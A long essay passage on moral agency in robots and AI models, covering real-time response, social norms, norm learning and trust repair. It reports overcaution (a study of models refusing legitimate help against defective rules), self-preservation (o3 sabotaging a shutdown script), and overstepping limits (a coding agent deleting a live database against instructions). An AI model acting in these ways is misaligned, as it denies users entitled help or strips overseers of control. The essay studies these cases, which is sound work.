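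Researchers have used virtual reality to simulate deaths as well as shocks. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) found that people were more likely to sacrifice one person to save many when they had to act in a virtual scene than when they only judged the case, and their hearts beat faster. Other results are mixed. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* describes a study by Carlos Navarrete's team in which 90% of participants diverted a virtual trolley, the usual figure for written versions, and more aroused participants were less likely to do so. Indrajeet Patil's team found that people were both more aroused and more willing to sacrifice someone when they saw the dilemma on a screen than when they read it. The team suggested that seeing the train hit people had drawn attention to the outcome.

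There may be no single way that people behave "in real life". *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts* (Vives and Caspar, 2025) makes this point about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The best-known result is that 65% of participants gave what they thought was the maximum shock, but the rate varied a great deal with the set-up.

Tests on written cases call for caution because they don't show whether a machine can respond in time. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes ten criteria for judging language models by their moral behaviour, such as sensitivity to context and openness to correction. He illustrates them with an autonomous bus, and reports that ChatGPT-4o handled the bus's dilemmas impressively. But the model was given finished descriptions, whereas a bus that needed several seconds to reach the same answer at a crossing would already have driven through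 it.

### Robots and software agents under time pressure

Current robots are much quicker than Winfield's. Many run on foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on very varied data and adapt to many tasks. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini Robotics describes a large model in a data centre working with a small one on the robot. Together they took about a quarter of a second to get from a camera image to a movement. In the invented example, that delay alone would cut the chance of catching the woman from 90% to about 65%. The delay has probably shortened since the report.

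Such robots usually plan a short sequence of movements at a time, and many used to pause between sequences. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), Kevin Black, Manuel Galliker and Sergey Levine had the robot plan its next sequence while still carrying out the current one. The robot keeps the movements it will start before the new plan is ready and revises the rest, so it can adjust without stopping. The robots kept working well when the researchers added delays of up to a fifth of a second.

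People can also correct some robots mid-task. *Hi Robot* (2025), by Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues, describes a system in which one model chooses the next step and another controls the arms. The first model chooses again about once a second, or as soon as someone speaks. If someone watching the robot clear a table says that an item isn't rubbish, the robot changes what it does. That is fast enough for clearing a table or offering someone a pill, but too slow for catching a person who falls.

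Software agents face time pressure too. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), by Yule Wen and colleagues, tested language models on games that continued while the models were thinking. Models that answered quickly made poor plans, and models that planned carefully often answered too late. The best results came from running a fast process alongside a slow one and letting the fast one use the slow one's unfinished reasoning. Although the agents had no bodies, this design is close to the mixture of fast reaction and slower evaluation that Allen describes.

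For much of what software agents do, however, the danger is that they act before anyone can stop them. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it not to change anything. Nothing was urgent, so asking for permission would have done little harm, whereas a mistake could do enormous damage. Under the stopping rule, the agent should clearly have waited.

An agent also has to accept correction. In 7 of 100 test runs by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, although its instructions were to allow the shutdown. Agents may also ignore a genuine warning because they suspect a trick, as Hsu and Arnesen's tests suggested. An agent in the middle of a task has to decide quickly whether the person interrupting it is entitled to do so, which sometimes depends on local norms it has not yet learned.

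### A body or a place in the loop

An agent is in the loop when it receives information as events unfold and can act in time to influence them. Most of the evidence suggests that being in the loop matters more than having a body. The program that guided Winfield's robot ran on a laptop beside the arena and got the position of everything from a separate tracking system. The robot's wheels mattered because they allowed it to block someone's path.

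*Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence for next-generation autonomous robotic agents*, another paper from the Genoa institute where Morasso works, takes the opposite view. It argues that software alone can't capture cognition, because cognition arises from continual, partly physical interaction between brain, body and environment. It also stresses simulating an action before performing it, but Winfield's laptop did that in a crude way. The interaction may well need physical parts without all of them having to belong to the agent.

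Emergency call handlers adjust to a situation in real time without being there. A handler talks a frightened caller through chest compressions on someone who has collapsed, counts the rhythm aloud, listens to what is happening and corrects the caller who slows down. The handler is miles away and can only speak and listen. A handler who was in the room but could respond only once every five minutes would be nearly useless. A defender of embodiment can say that handlers understand panic because they have felt it, but that is a claim about how they learned and doesn't show that they need a body at the scene.

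The handler does need the caller's hands. If the woman is alone when she begins to sway, a voice on her phone can't hold her up, however good its timing. An assistant that was listening could tell her to sit down on the bed, and could ring the nurse if it heard her fall. A robot standing next to her might catch her if its arm was strong enough and it had already started to move.

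## Following social norms when expectations change

The household partly determines whether a nurse may take hold of a patient who has waved her away. In some homes nobody minds a steadying hand, while in others the nurse has to ask each time. People seldom write such rules down, and the rules can change between visits, so an agent that perfectly follows the rule it learned last month may now be behaving badly.

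### Rules that rest on expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain type of situation and prefer to follow it if they believe both that enough other people follow it and that enough other people expect them to follow it. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Some people will conform only if those who expect them to might also reward or punish them.

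A social norm differs from a habit because people's preference for following it depends on their expectations about others. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to. Moral rules needn't depend on expectations either. A nurse who thinks it wrong to force pills on people will still think so on a ward where everyone does it.

Suppose two nurses work alternate nights, and each can restock the supply trolley for the other or leave it empty. If both restock, each gets 3 points of benefit, and if neither does, each gets 1. A nurse who leaves the trolley empty while her colleague restocks gets 4, and the colleague gets 0. Someone who cares only about her own benefit will never restock, since leaving the trolley empty gets her one more point whatever her colleague does. Bicchieri's norm follower instead most wants both of them to restock, but would rather neither did than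 be the only one restocking. Her choice therefore depends on what she expects her colleague to do, and it may change after she has found the trolley empty a couple of times. A benevolent nurse might keep restocking regardless.

A norm can stop applying in several ways. Suppose a patient forgot her evening pill twice last month and agreed that whoever was on duty would sit with her until she swallowed it. Yesterday everyone, including her, expected this. Today she says that she has an alarm now and would rather take the pill alone, so the expectation behind the rule is gone. Alternatively, her brother is visiting, and the rule was never meant for times when someone else would see her being supervised. Or suppose the nurse is visiting as a neighbour on her day off, and nobody expects a neighbour to stand over her. In each case, if the nurse stayed to watch her take the pill, she would be wrong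 to say that she was only doing what she did yesterday.

The text-only assistant could store last month's agreement, but it would have trouble finding out that the agreement has lapsed, because it can't see the brother, and the woman may not think to mention him. It doesn't need a body to follow a norm in Bicchieri's sense, though. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which people may not be aware of until something challenges them. To find out whether someone tells the truth because of a norm, she suggests asking whether they would still do so if they learned that everyone else systematically lied. Researchers could test a machine the same way, by changing what people expect and watching whether its behaviour changes.

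A social setting is harder for a moral agent to do without than a body. Bicchieri defines a norm as existing only because people believe it exists and expect things of one another, so an agent with no information about those expectations can at best follow a rule that happens to match the norm.

### How context switches norms on

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz divide moral competence in robots into a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral judgment, moral action and moral communication. The last three depend on the norms. Suppose the care robot hears a visitor shouting at the woman. It needs a norm against shouting to judge that the visitor has done wrong, to keep its own voice down, and to explain why it is asking him to stop. The vocabulary, which includes words for blaming and apologising, matters mostly for communication.

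This list includes neither a body nor feelings. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle considers it an advantage that robots don't feel anger, envy or fear, because these emotions can bias moral judgment.

The number of norms worries him more. He speculates that people know more norms than words, far too many to program in advance. People cope because only a few norms are active at a time. The sights and sounds of a place activate the relevant ones, usually without any thought. Bicchieri describes much the same process, in which people match a new situation to ones they remember and the match calls up a rule. Someone who misreads the situation will therefore follow the wrong rule smoothly. A robot that classed the woman's bedroom as a hospital ward might come in without knocking.

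*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) describes an experiment that suggests people tie norms closely to places. A hundred people looked at pictures of scenes such as a library, a boardroom and a jogging path, and typed what one is allowed, forbidden or supposed to do there. The researchers took the seven most frequent answers of each type for each of eight scenes. Among these answers, 95% of the things one is supposed to do and 84% of the things one is allowed to do came up for only one scene. The task probably exaggerates how much norms differ between places, because someone who sees a picture of a library will mention keeping quiet but not norms that apply in all the scenes, such as wearing clothes.

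Malle expects robots to have an easier time than people because they will work in limited roles. A robot in a home for the elderly doesn't need to know how to behave in a kindergarten. That was a reasonable hope in 2015, but a language model on a phone has no such limited role. People can use it at a funeral or an office party, and it often can't tell which setting it is in. Even models that can see the scene miss many of its unspoken norms.

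An agent that knows which norms are active still needs a way to handle conflicts between them. Scheutz uses the case of a care robot that can't reach its supervisor while its patient is in pain to show why a list of forbidden actions isn't enough. If the designers forbid giving medicine without approval, the robot may do nothing. If they then forbid doing nothing, every option is forbidden and the robot can't use the list to choose. Scheutz thinks a human carer's decision would probably depend on how bad the pain was, how much she felt for the patient, and whether she could later justify breaking the rule.

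If a carer acts without consulting her supervisor because the line is down, whether she needs to justify it depends on whether the rule to consult still applies. If everyone understands that carers need to consult the supervisor only when the line is working, she has nothing to explain. If the rule still applies, she has broken it and owes the supervisor an account of what she did, even if she was right to do it.

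### Learning a norm from uncertain evidence

According to Malle, people learn norms by noticing what usually happens and how others react when it doesn't, and from what others tell them to do. Sarathy and colleagues designed a learning method that can in principle use both kinds of evidence. It relies on Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning from incomplete evidence that distinguishes not knowing from differing opinions.

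The method gives each norm an interval between 0 and 1. The lower number is the support for the norm, and the upper number is 1 minus the support against it. Before the agent has seen anything, the interval runs from 0 to 1. An interval from 0.45 to 0.55 means that the agent has a lot of evidence, evenly split for and against the norm. A single probability of 0.5 could mean either that the evidence is split or that the agent has none.

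Learning then works as follows:

1. The agent records the context, the action, and whether the norm would permit, forbid or require that action.
2. It treats each observation as a vote for the norm, a vote against it or no vote. A designer can make some sources count for more than others.
3. It multiplies the old lower number by a weight p1, multiplies the lower number that the new evidence supports by a weight p2, and adds the results. The two weights sum to 1. It does the same for the upper number.
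4. It repeats this for every further observation.

Suppose the care robot is learning whether carers may discuss the woman's medicine while she has visitors. Let p1 be 0.8 and p2 be 0.2, and assume every observation is fully reliable, so a vote for the norm has the values 1 and 1 and a vote against it has the values 0 and 0.

| What the robot observes | Lower number | Upper number | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
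| Nothing yet | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The nurse discusses the pills in front of a visitor | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A second carer does the same | 0.36 | 1 | 0.68 |
| The woman asks them not to | 0.288 | 0.8 | 0.544 |

In the last row, the lower number is 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.288 and the upper number is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The interval narrows with each observation, as it should. But the robot still rates it slightly more likely than not that carers may discuss the pills, even though the only person entitled to decide has just said no.

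A long history makes this worse. If weeks of evidence had brought the interval to between 0.9 and 1, the woman would have to object three times before the midpoint fell below a half, whereas the nurse would need to be told only once. A designer could fix this case by giving the woman's words a p2 of 0.9, which would immediately bring the interval down to between 0.09 and 0.1. But the designer would then need to know whose word settles which question, and couldn't learn that by counting votes.

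Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on the answers of another 360 people, who had judged whether various actions were permitted in each scene. Two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom, learning as they went. One always knew which room it was in, while the other became unsure near the door and counted what it observed there towards both rooms. Everyone surveyed thought talking was fine in the boardroom, but only 42% thought so for the library. The agent that knew where it was ended with an interval of 0.27 to 0.64 for talking in the library, which contains 0.42. The unsure agent ended with a narrower interval, 0.57 to 0.78, which does not. Its interval was narrower because it counted more observations towards the library, but some of those belonged to the boardroom.

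*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) implements the same kind of norm in Pepper, a humanoid robot. When Pepper encountered a new type of scene, it learned the scene's norms through active learning, in which the learner chooses what to find out. The arithmetic of the update rule is the same with or without the robot, but Pepper's body lets it be in the room and see which room it is.

The method also treats people's behaviour as evidence of what they endorse, so it assumes that someone who keeps quiet in the library endorses quiet. Bicchieri's examples show how this can mislead. Many women may dislike wearing a veil but wear one because each believes that the others expect it. She also cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, a starving people in East Africa who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them under an obligation to return it. A robot that watched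 the Ik would see no help given or returned, and might conclude that they had no norm of repaying favours, although that norm was strong enough to make them work at night.

### The cost of being unpredictable

People may follow a norm even when nobody will punish them for breaking it, and knowing the norm doesn't explain why. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) propose that people conform partly because being unpredictable to others takes more physical energy. In a later essay, *Our brains use morality to save energy*, Theriault gives the example of being the only guest at a Halloween party without a costume, which feels bad even though no one will punish the guest.

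The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. According to Theriault and colleagues, it saves some of this by predicting what it is about to sense and processing mainly the errors in its predictions. Other people are a large source of such errors. If the nurse does something the woman didn't expect, the woman learns from it and may start to behave differently. The nurse's own predictions about her then begin to fail, and her brain has to spend energy on revising them. In the simplest form of their model:

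nurse's prediction error ∝ |b − p|

Here b is what the nurse does, p is what the woman predicted the nurse would do, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Both b and p are lists of features marked present (1) or absent (0). If the woman expects the nurse to knock, sit down and not mention the pill, p is (1, 1, 0). If the nurse instead walks in without knocking, sits down and asks about the pill, b is (0, 1, 1), which differs from p in two places. On this account, the nurse learns over time that such mismatches lead to unpleasant uncertainty, and the unease she comes to feel before causing one is the sense of should.

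The paper distinguishes this feeling, the sense of should, from wanting a good reputation and from moral obligation, which can require someone to defy expectations by telling an unwelcome truth. The sense of should can therefore work against morality. For example, a new nurse would feel pressure to hurry her patients if the ward's staff expected it. People also can't always conform, because someone who always gave way would be taken advantage of, and people need to try new things to learn.

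The reasoning is ingenious, but the extra energy that breaking a norm is supposed to require remains hypothetical. Theriault and colleagues build their model from general findings about brains, and they acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how prediction error relates to energy use. Breaking a norm also probably does not always make people harder to predict. If the nurse walks in while the woman is undressed, she can predict the woman's reaction very well. Theriault and colleagues allow for such cases but consider them atypical. A breach that nobody notices should require no extra energy either, so only the nurse's learned unease would deter her from it.

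If the account is right, human conformity depends causally on the body, which raises the question of what could play the same role in a machine. Surprise adds little to a language model's work, because the model does about the same amount of computation for each word whether or not it predicted the woman's last message. Prediction errors do drive its early training, but that training penalises the model for failing to predict people's words, whereas the nurse is penalised for behaving in a way that other people failed to predict.

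Designers could add a penalty for surprising people. But a robot could avoid surprising the woman either by conforming to her expectations or by preventing them from changing. It might hold her to her routine and discourage her from having visitors. In *The epistemic value of conformity*, a comment on the theory, Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021) point out that a motive based on prediction is fragile, and this may be one way it can fail.

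A machine without a metabolism could also have a practical reason to conform, because people who know what a robot will do can work around it, and they may trust it less if it breaks their expectations. Or training might give the machine a disposition to conform. The "nervous" pattern that seemed to restrain Claude Sonnet 4.5 from blackmail may be something like this disposition, though no one has tested whether the pattern responds to breaches of ordinary social norms.

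### Different norms for people and machines

A robot that learned perfectly how nurses behave might still not know how it should behave, because people expect different things of robots than of nurses. In 2015 Malle, Scheutz and colleagues gave people a version of the trolley dilemma in which the decision-maker was either a human or a robot. People blamed the human more for sacrificing one person to save several than for doing nothing, but they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found the same asymmetry in three further studies, in which acting killed one person and doing nothing let four die.

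People showed the asymmetry when they saw a picture of a mechanical-looking robot, but they judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human. A body therefore matters here for reasons unrelated to the robot's abilities. Two care robots that run the same software might need different norms if only one of them has a face.

Later work suggests that people care whom a robot saves as well as how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a dilemma in which a robot had to save either one innocent victim of an accident or two people who were to blame for it. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent victim, and a web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern.

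All these participants judged stories about emergencies that few of them will ever face. The results don't show whether the woman would mind a robot sitting on the edge of her bed, as the nurse sometimes does, but they give reason to doubt that the same answer applies to the nurse and the robot. Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community. That seems right, as long as these include norms for robots, which people in most places are still making up. Those norms may change quickly as people get used to robots, so evidence from 2015 is already a doubtful guide.

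### Rules that do not deserve compliance

Many of the rules around the woman's bed were written down by her care agency, landlord and insurer, who can enforce them. These rules aren't social norms, and they don't lapse merely because people stop expecting others to follow them, but she may still have good reason to break one.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether language models can tell such rules from good ones. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule. In some, the rule was fair and a model ought to refuse. In the others, the rule had one of four kinds of defect. In the woman's home, for example, her care agency might forbid her to have guests, which it has no authority to do. It might demand a form that serves no purpose, or enforce a sensible rule only against her. Or the rule might be sound and properly applied,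 but she has a compelling reason to break it, as with the patient in pain whose supervisor can't be reached. The researchers kept only cases in which a moderate, impartial reader would see the problem immediately.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about defective rules and 4.2% of those about fair ones, so they made some distinction but still turned down about three quarters of the people who had a good case. Among the requests about defective rules, they helped most when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least when a valid rule had a justified exception (22.7%).

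Dangerous content explains only some of the models' refusals. A filter marked 57.4% of the defective-rule cases as needing knowledge that could also be used for harm, such as how to breach computer security. In the remaining cases, the models still refused 59.6% of the time.

The model families differed widely. Every version of GPT-5.4 helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests about defective rules, and extra time to reason made little difference. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair rules, so it was more permissive but no better at telling defective rules from fair ones. Claude and Gemini did best at considering whether a rule was legitimate. No model had both a high rate of help against defective rules and a low rate against fair ones.

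Pattison and colleagues attribute the refusals to the models' training rather than a lack of ability. In 57.5% of the responses about defective rules, the model considered whether the user was really obliged to follow the rule, and more than half of the refusals came after it had done so. They conclude that something overrides the models' moral reasoning before it can affect their behaviour. They suspect safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests and is known to make them refuse harmless ones that look similar. They cite a study of 32 models that found a correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how much it tended to refuse needlessly.

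The large differences between model families support this diagnosis, because GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 are both highly capable and differ mainly in what their developers trained them to do. The 57.5% figure is weaker support, because another language model did the scoring, and human reviewers found that it too readily credited responses with engaging with the rule's defect. The study also didn't compare models before and after safety training, which would test the diagnosis directly.

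It is also debatable how many of the refusals were mistakes. The total includes every response that didn't help the user break the rule, even if it offered sympathy, general information or a legal route to the same end. And the models had only the user's side of the story. The researchers knew that a landlord was discriminating because they had set the case up that way, but in real use many tenants who ask a model for help leave things out. A friend of the tenant would have the same problem and would probably ask who made the rule and what reason the landlord gave. Each model could reply only once in this test, so a reply that began with those questions would presumably have counted as a refusal.

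## How trust is earned, lost and repaired

When a tenant complains to a model, each has to decide how far to believe the other. The woman in bed faces the tenant's decision every evening, because she can't tell by looking whether the pill in the cup is the one her doctor prescribed. She has to take somebody's word for it or go without the pill.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could tell the time by them. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed his neighbours, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his goodwill. Someone who trusts another person depends on that person's goodwill, and so can be betrayed. As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as accepted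 vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will, or lack of goodwill.

A woman relies on a dispenser to release a tablet at nine, and she is annoyed if it jams. If her nurse swapped the tablet for a cheaper one and kept the difference, the woman would feel betrayed, even if the cheaper one worked just as well.

Baier also thought that people who trust usually put something they value in another person's care and give that person some discretion over it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her, however kindly she meant it. If the woman admits that she has been hiding her pills, she may trust the nurse to judge whether the doctor needs to know, but not to ring her daughter. Because trust involves discretion, it is hard to combine with close supervision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,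 people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them, but they don't trust them.

On Baier's account, nobody can trust a machine unless it can have goodwill. If goodwill is a stable disposition to look after someone's interests, a machine might have it without a body. If goodwill has to include feeling, nobody knows how to check whether a machine has it. The philosopher Katherine Hawley avoided this difficulty by treating trust as relying on someone to meet a commitment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she denied that motives or goodwill distinguish trust from reliance. An assistant that agrees to remind the woman at nine has done roughly what a person does when making a commitment, though the commitment may really be the company's.

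Experimenters mostly don't address this dispute. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) uses a common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. This definition doesn't require goodwill, so what experimenters call trust in a robot may often be what Baier would call reliance.

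### Why cooperation needs trust

*How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) argues that societies adopt norms, including moral ones, to protect the trust that cooperation needs. This reverses the usual view that morality comes first and trust is what well-behaved people get in return. A society gains resources when its members cooperate, but each of them has to act without being sure that the others will do their part. Anyone who cares only about their own reward will exploit that vulnerability, and norms discourage them from doing so.

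The two nurses who share a supply trolley are in this position, since the trolley stays empty if each thinks only of herself. Kuipers's own example is driving. When people could drive anywhere on the road, they had to go slowly and still got into jams and accidents. Once nearly everyone kept to the right, nobody had to negotiate with each oncoming driver.

Kuipers argues that robots that look after elderly people or drive cars will have to follow norms and earn trust too. They must sometimes respond before they have time to deliberate, in situations too varied for simple rules to cover. They need to learn from experience, from watching others and from what people tell them. They must also be able to explain their decisions, partly so that people can correct the bad ones. Kuipers proposes a robot that quickly matches its situation to stored cases and acts, then evaluates the result more slowly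 and stores it as a new case.

In Kuipers's argument, whoever does the trusting is vulnerable, but the robot doesn't need to be vulnerable or even alive. He also says that a robot can follow norms without being a true moral agent that takes responsibility for what it does. But his argument explains why people need robots to be trustworthy better than it explains why a robot would be trustworthy. A nurse who betrays her patients can lose her job, and she cares about losing it. Kuipers accepts that if a robot lost its place in society, only its designers, makers and owners would care. Their interest may be enough to make the robot reliable, much as a shopkeeper's interest in profit keeps the food safe.

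### When trust is worth the risk

Someone deciding whether to trust can compare what she might gain with what she might lose. Call the gain G if the other party honours her trust, the loss L if it doesn't, and the chance that it does p. On average, trusting brings her pG − (1 − p)L, which is more than zero when

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose the care robot saves the woman 10 points' worth of trouble if it sorts her evening pills correctly, and does 40 points of harm if it makes a mistake. The threshold is 40/(40 + 10), or 0.8, so she should let it sort them only if she expects it to get them right more than 80% of the time. If a mistake could put her in hospital, which would be 990 points of harm, the threshold rises to 0.99. If the robot is only choosing music and a bad choice does 1 point of harm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so she can sensibly trust the same robot with the music but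 not with the pills.

She also needs a way to estimate p. A simple method is to add 1 to the robot's successes and 2 to its attempts, then divide the first total by the second. With no record, this gives a half. Each further evening changes the estimate, but by less as the record grows.

| Evenings without a mistake so far | Estimate of p | Estimate after one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
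| 18 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

After four good evenings, a single mistake takes the robot below the threshold of 0.8, and the woman should stop using it. After 98 good evenings, a single mistake hardly matters. The robot with four good evenings would need four more to get back above 0.8, but the woman won't see them if she has stopped using it. Early distrust can therefore last even when it is mistaken, because it cuts off the evidence that would correct it. One solution is to let the robot sort the pills while the nurse checks them, which lowers L and lets the record grow.

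The method treats every failure alike, but people don't. Sebo and colleagues describe research in which people give more weight to successes when judging competence and to failures when judging integrity. People still think a mathematician who solves a hard problem is brilliant after he makes a mistake in addition, but they think a student who cheats in one exam is a cheat, however many exams he took honestly. They have some reason to judge integrity this way, because a carer who steals only when nobody is looking will have the same spotless record as an honest one until somebody catches him. The 98 good evenings were never much evidence of what he would do unobserved, so they give people little reason to trust him after he is caught.

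### Sharing a room with a robot

People often have to decide whether to trust a carer who has no track record yet, so they judge by what they can see. A robot in the room gives them more to see than text on a phone does.

In one experiment, people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases. But when the robot was in the room, they were more likely to follow its odd request to throw a book in the bin, and they gave it more personal space. These differences are doubtful evidence of trust. Someone might bin a book because it feels awkward to refuse a robot in the same room, and people don't usually keep their distance from those they trust.

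*The benefit of being physically present*, a 2015 survey of 33 experimental works, compared robots in the same room as people, real robots shown on a screen, and animated characters with no physical body. Robots were more persuasive, and people saw them more positively, when they were in the room than when they were on a screen. But a real robot on video had no such advantage over an animated one, so the benefit seemed to come from sharing the room with people. The survey mostly assessed the direction of the effects and didn't combine their sizes.

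More recent analyses that did combine study results found less evidence that a physical body helps. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* pooled 30 studies of 1,944 people and found no significant effect of physical presence on how well people accept robots (average effect 0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.16). The separate result for trust wasn't significant either. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between physical and virtual robots in how humanlike or socially present they seemed, or in how much people engaged with them. They didn't analyse trust, and their estimates were imprecise. For engagement, the data were consistent with anything from a moderate effect to none.

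Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. Esterwood and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis in which physical robots had an advantage on objective measures but not on people's own reports. That pattern would fit the example of the book in the bin, if people comply more with a robot beside them without thinking any better of it. But Esterwood and colleagues didn't find it for engagement, though they had only five studies that measured engagement objectively.

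The setting probably matters too. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, reports that in healthcare, people followed instructions more and showed more trust when the instructions came from a physical robot than when they came from a tablet. Some of the benefit may come from having any visible figure. In a study described in *AI Apology* (2024), people trusted both a physical robot and a virtual one more than a plain map display, and were less stressed with them, but the study reported no direct difference between the two robots.

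In the experiments in *Too good to be true* (2024), people were more likely to accept a cookie from a human in the room than from a human on a screen, but a robot's physical presence made no difference. Adding money to the offer made people less likely to accept. When a human made the offer, acceptance fell from 64.8% for the cookie alone to 24.1% for the cookie with two dollars. People apparently suspected a hidden motive, and they had similar suspicions of robots. So people do ask something like Baier's question about goodwill, even of a machine.

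A body can also discourage the openness that a carer needs. In a health interview experiment, people viewed a physical robot more positively and spent longer with it, but they disclosed the least to it. The woman might tell the text-only assistant about the hidden pills before she told the robot.

### Apologies, denials and explanations

Sebo and colleagues had 82 people play a shooting game on tablets against a small humanoid robot. Before the third of ten rounds, the robot promised not to use a power-up that froze the other player's spaceship, but it then used the power-up. With some players it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which made the broken promise look like incompetence, and with others it celebrated. After the round it either apologised or denied it.

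The players soon got a power-up of their own, which they could use to freeze the robot in return. This usually earned them fewer points, since freezing earned about 58 and the alternative earned about 90 on average. At this first opportunity, players were more likely to retaliate if the robot had celebrated or if it had denied what it did.

Denial had worked better in an earlier study of people. Participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. When he was accused of ignorance, they trusted him more if he apologised, but when he was accused of deliberate wrongdoing, they trusted him more if he denied it. The results may differ because the players had just seen the robot break its promise, so its denial was a second offence, whereas nobody watching the interview knew whether the accountant was guilty.

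Robots' attempts to repair broken trust have little effect overall. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts at repair with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

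This is roughly what we would expect from the woman's arithmetic. An apology doesn't add a good evening to the robot's record, so it should raise her estimate only if she learns something from it about future evenings. She learns very little from "I'm sorry" and more from "The label was smudged, so from now on I'll scan the barcode", provided that's true.

Other findings fit this too:

- *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their power to restore trust as failures accumulate, and that denial can be worse than saying nothing.
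- In the online study *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that made a promise and broke it lost more trust than one that had given a general apology.
- In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's expressive apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable.

Researchers disagree about how a machine should explain a failure. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies from chatbots, cites evidence that systems keep more trust by accepting a fault, such as the failure of an internal module, than by shifting the blame. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which blaming external factors was the most effective explanation. Different tasks might account for the conflicting results. The explanation that restores the most trust need not be true, and a designer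 who tuned a care robot to maximise trust scores could end up with a robot that blames external factors for its own mistakes.

*Who's Sorry Now* also considers the objection that a chatbot can't apologise because an apology requires beliefs and intentions, which it arguably lacks. One proposal is that users treat a chatbot's statements as a kind of pretence, much as they go along with a story. That might explain why an apology feels good, but pretending that the assistant is sorry gives the woman no reason to rely on its next answer. She needs it to behave differently, and it might do so whether or not it can be sorry.

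Most experiments on how robots repair trust used video, text or virtual robots, as *AI Apology* points out. Their findings may therefore apply better to a text-only assistant than their titles suggest, and less well to a physical robot that has just hurt someone. Participants also seldom have much to lose. A player whose spaceship can't move for fifteen seconds has accepted some vulnerability, but not the kind the woman accepts when she swallows the pill. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* remarks that researchers often define trust in terms of vulnerability and then overlook it.

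### Appearance and trustworthiness

People can trust a robot far more than it deserves. Kuipers cites research by Paul Robinette and colleagues in which people in an emergency followed a robot's guidance despite evidence that it was malfunctioning and its advice was bad. A face or physical presence doesn't make a robot better at a task such as sorting pills, but according to *Responsible Personalisation*, people tend to attribute competence and authority to robots with bodies.

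Although a body can mislead, it can also help people judge whether to trust an agent. The woman can see the robot's arm reach for the wrong bottle, but she can't see the assistant confuse two drugs with similar names. The nurse's body reveals even more, since her hands may shake with tiredness or her face may show doubt. These signs are useful because she doesn't fully control them and they help predict how well she will do. A robot's designer chooses its expressions, and could give it the same calm face whether or not it had read the label correctly.

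Baier suggested that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. This is a good test for trust that someone gains through a body. The woman would have reason to trust the robot less if she learned that she trusts it because of its large eyes and low voice, but not if she learned that she trusts it because it has sorted her pills correctly since March.

A text-only assistant can also pass this test, but it needs a record, which requires memory. Suppose it tells her on Monday that she can take her tablet with grapefruit juice, apologises when the nurse corrects it, and repeats the advice on Thursday because it kept nothing from Monday's conversation. Its apology was worthless, and it had no means of keeping any promise to do better. In *Social robots with Bertram Malle* (Byford and Malle, 2019), Malle says that robots should improve as people do, by learning from criticism,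 although designers have to take care over whom the robots learn from. That requires storage and a way to use what is stored, which software can have without a body.

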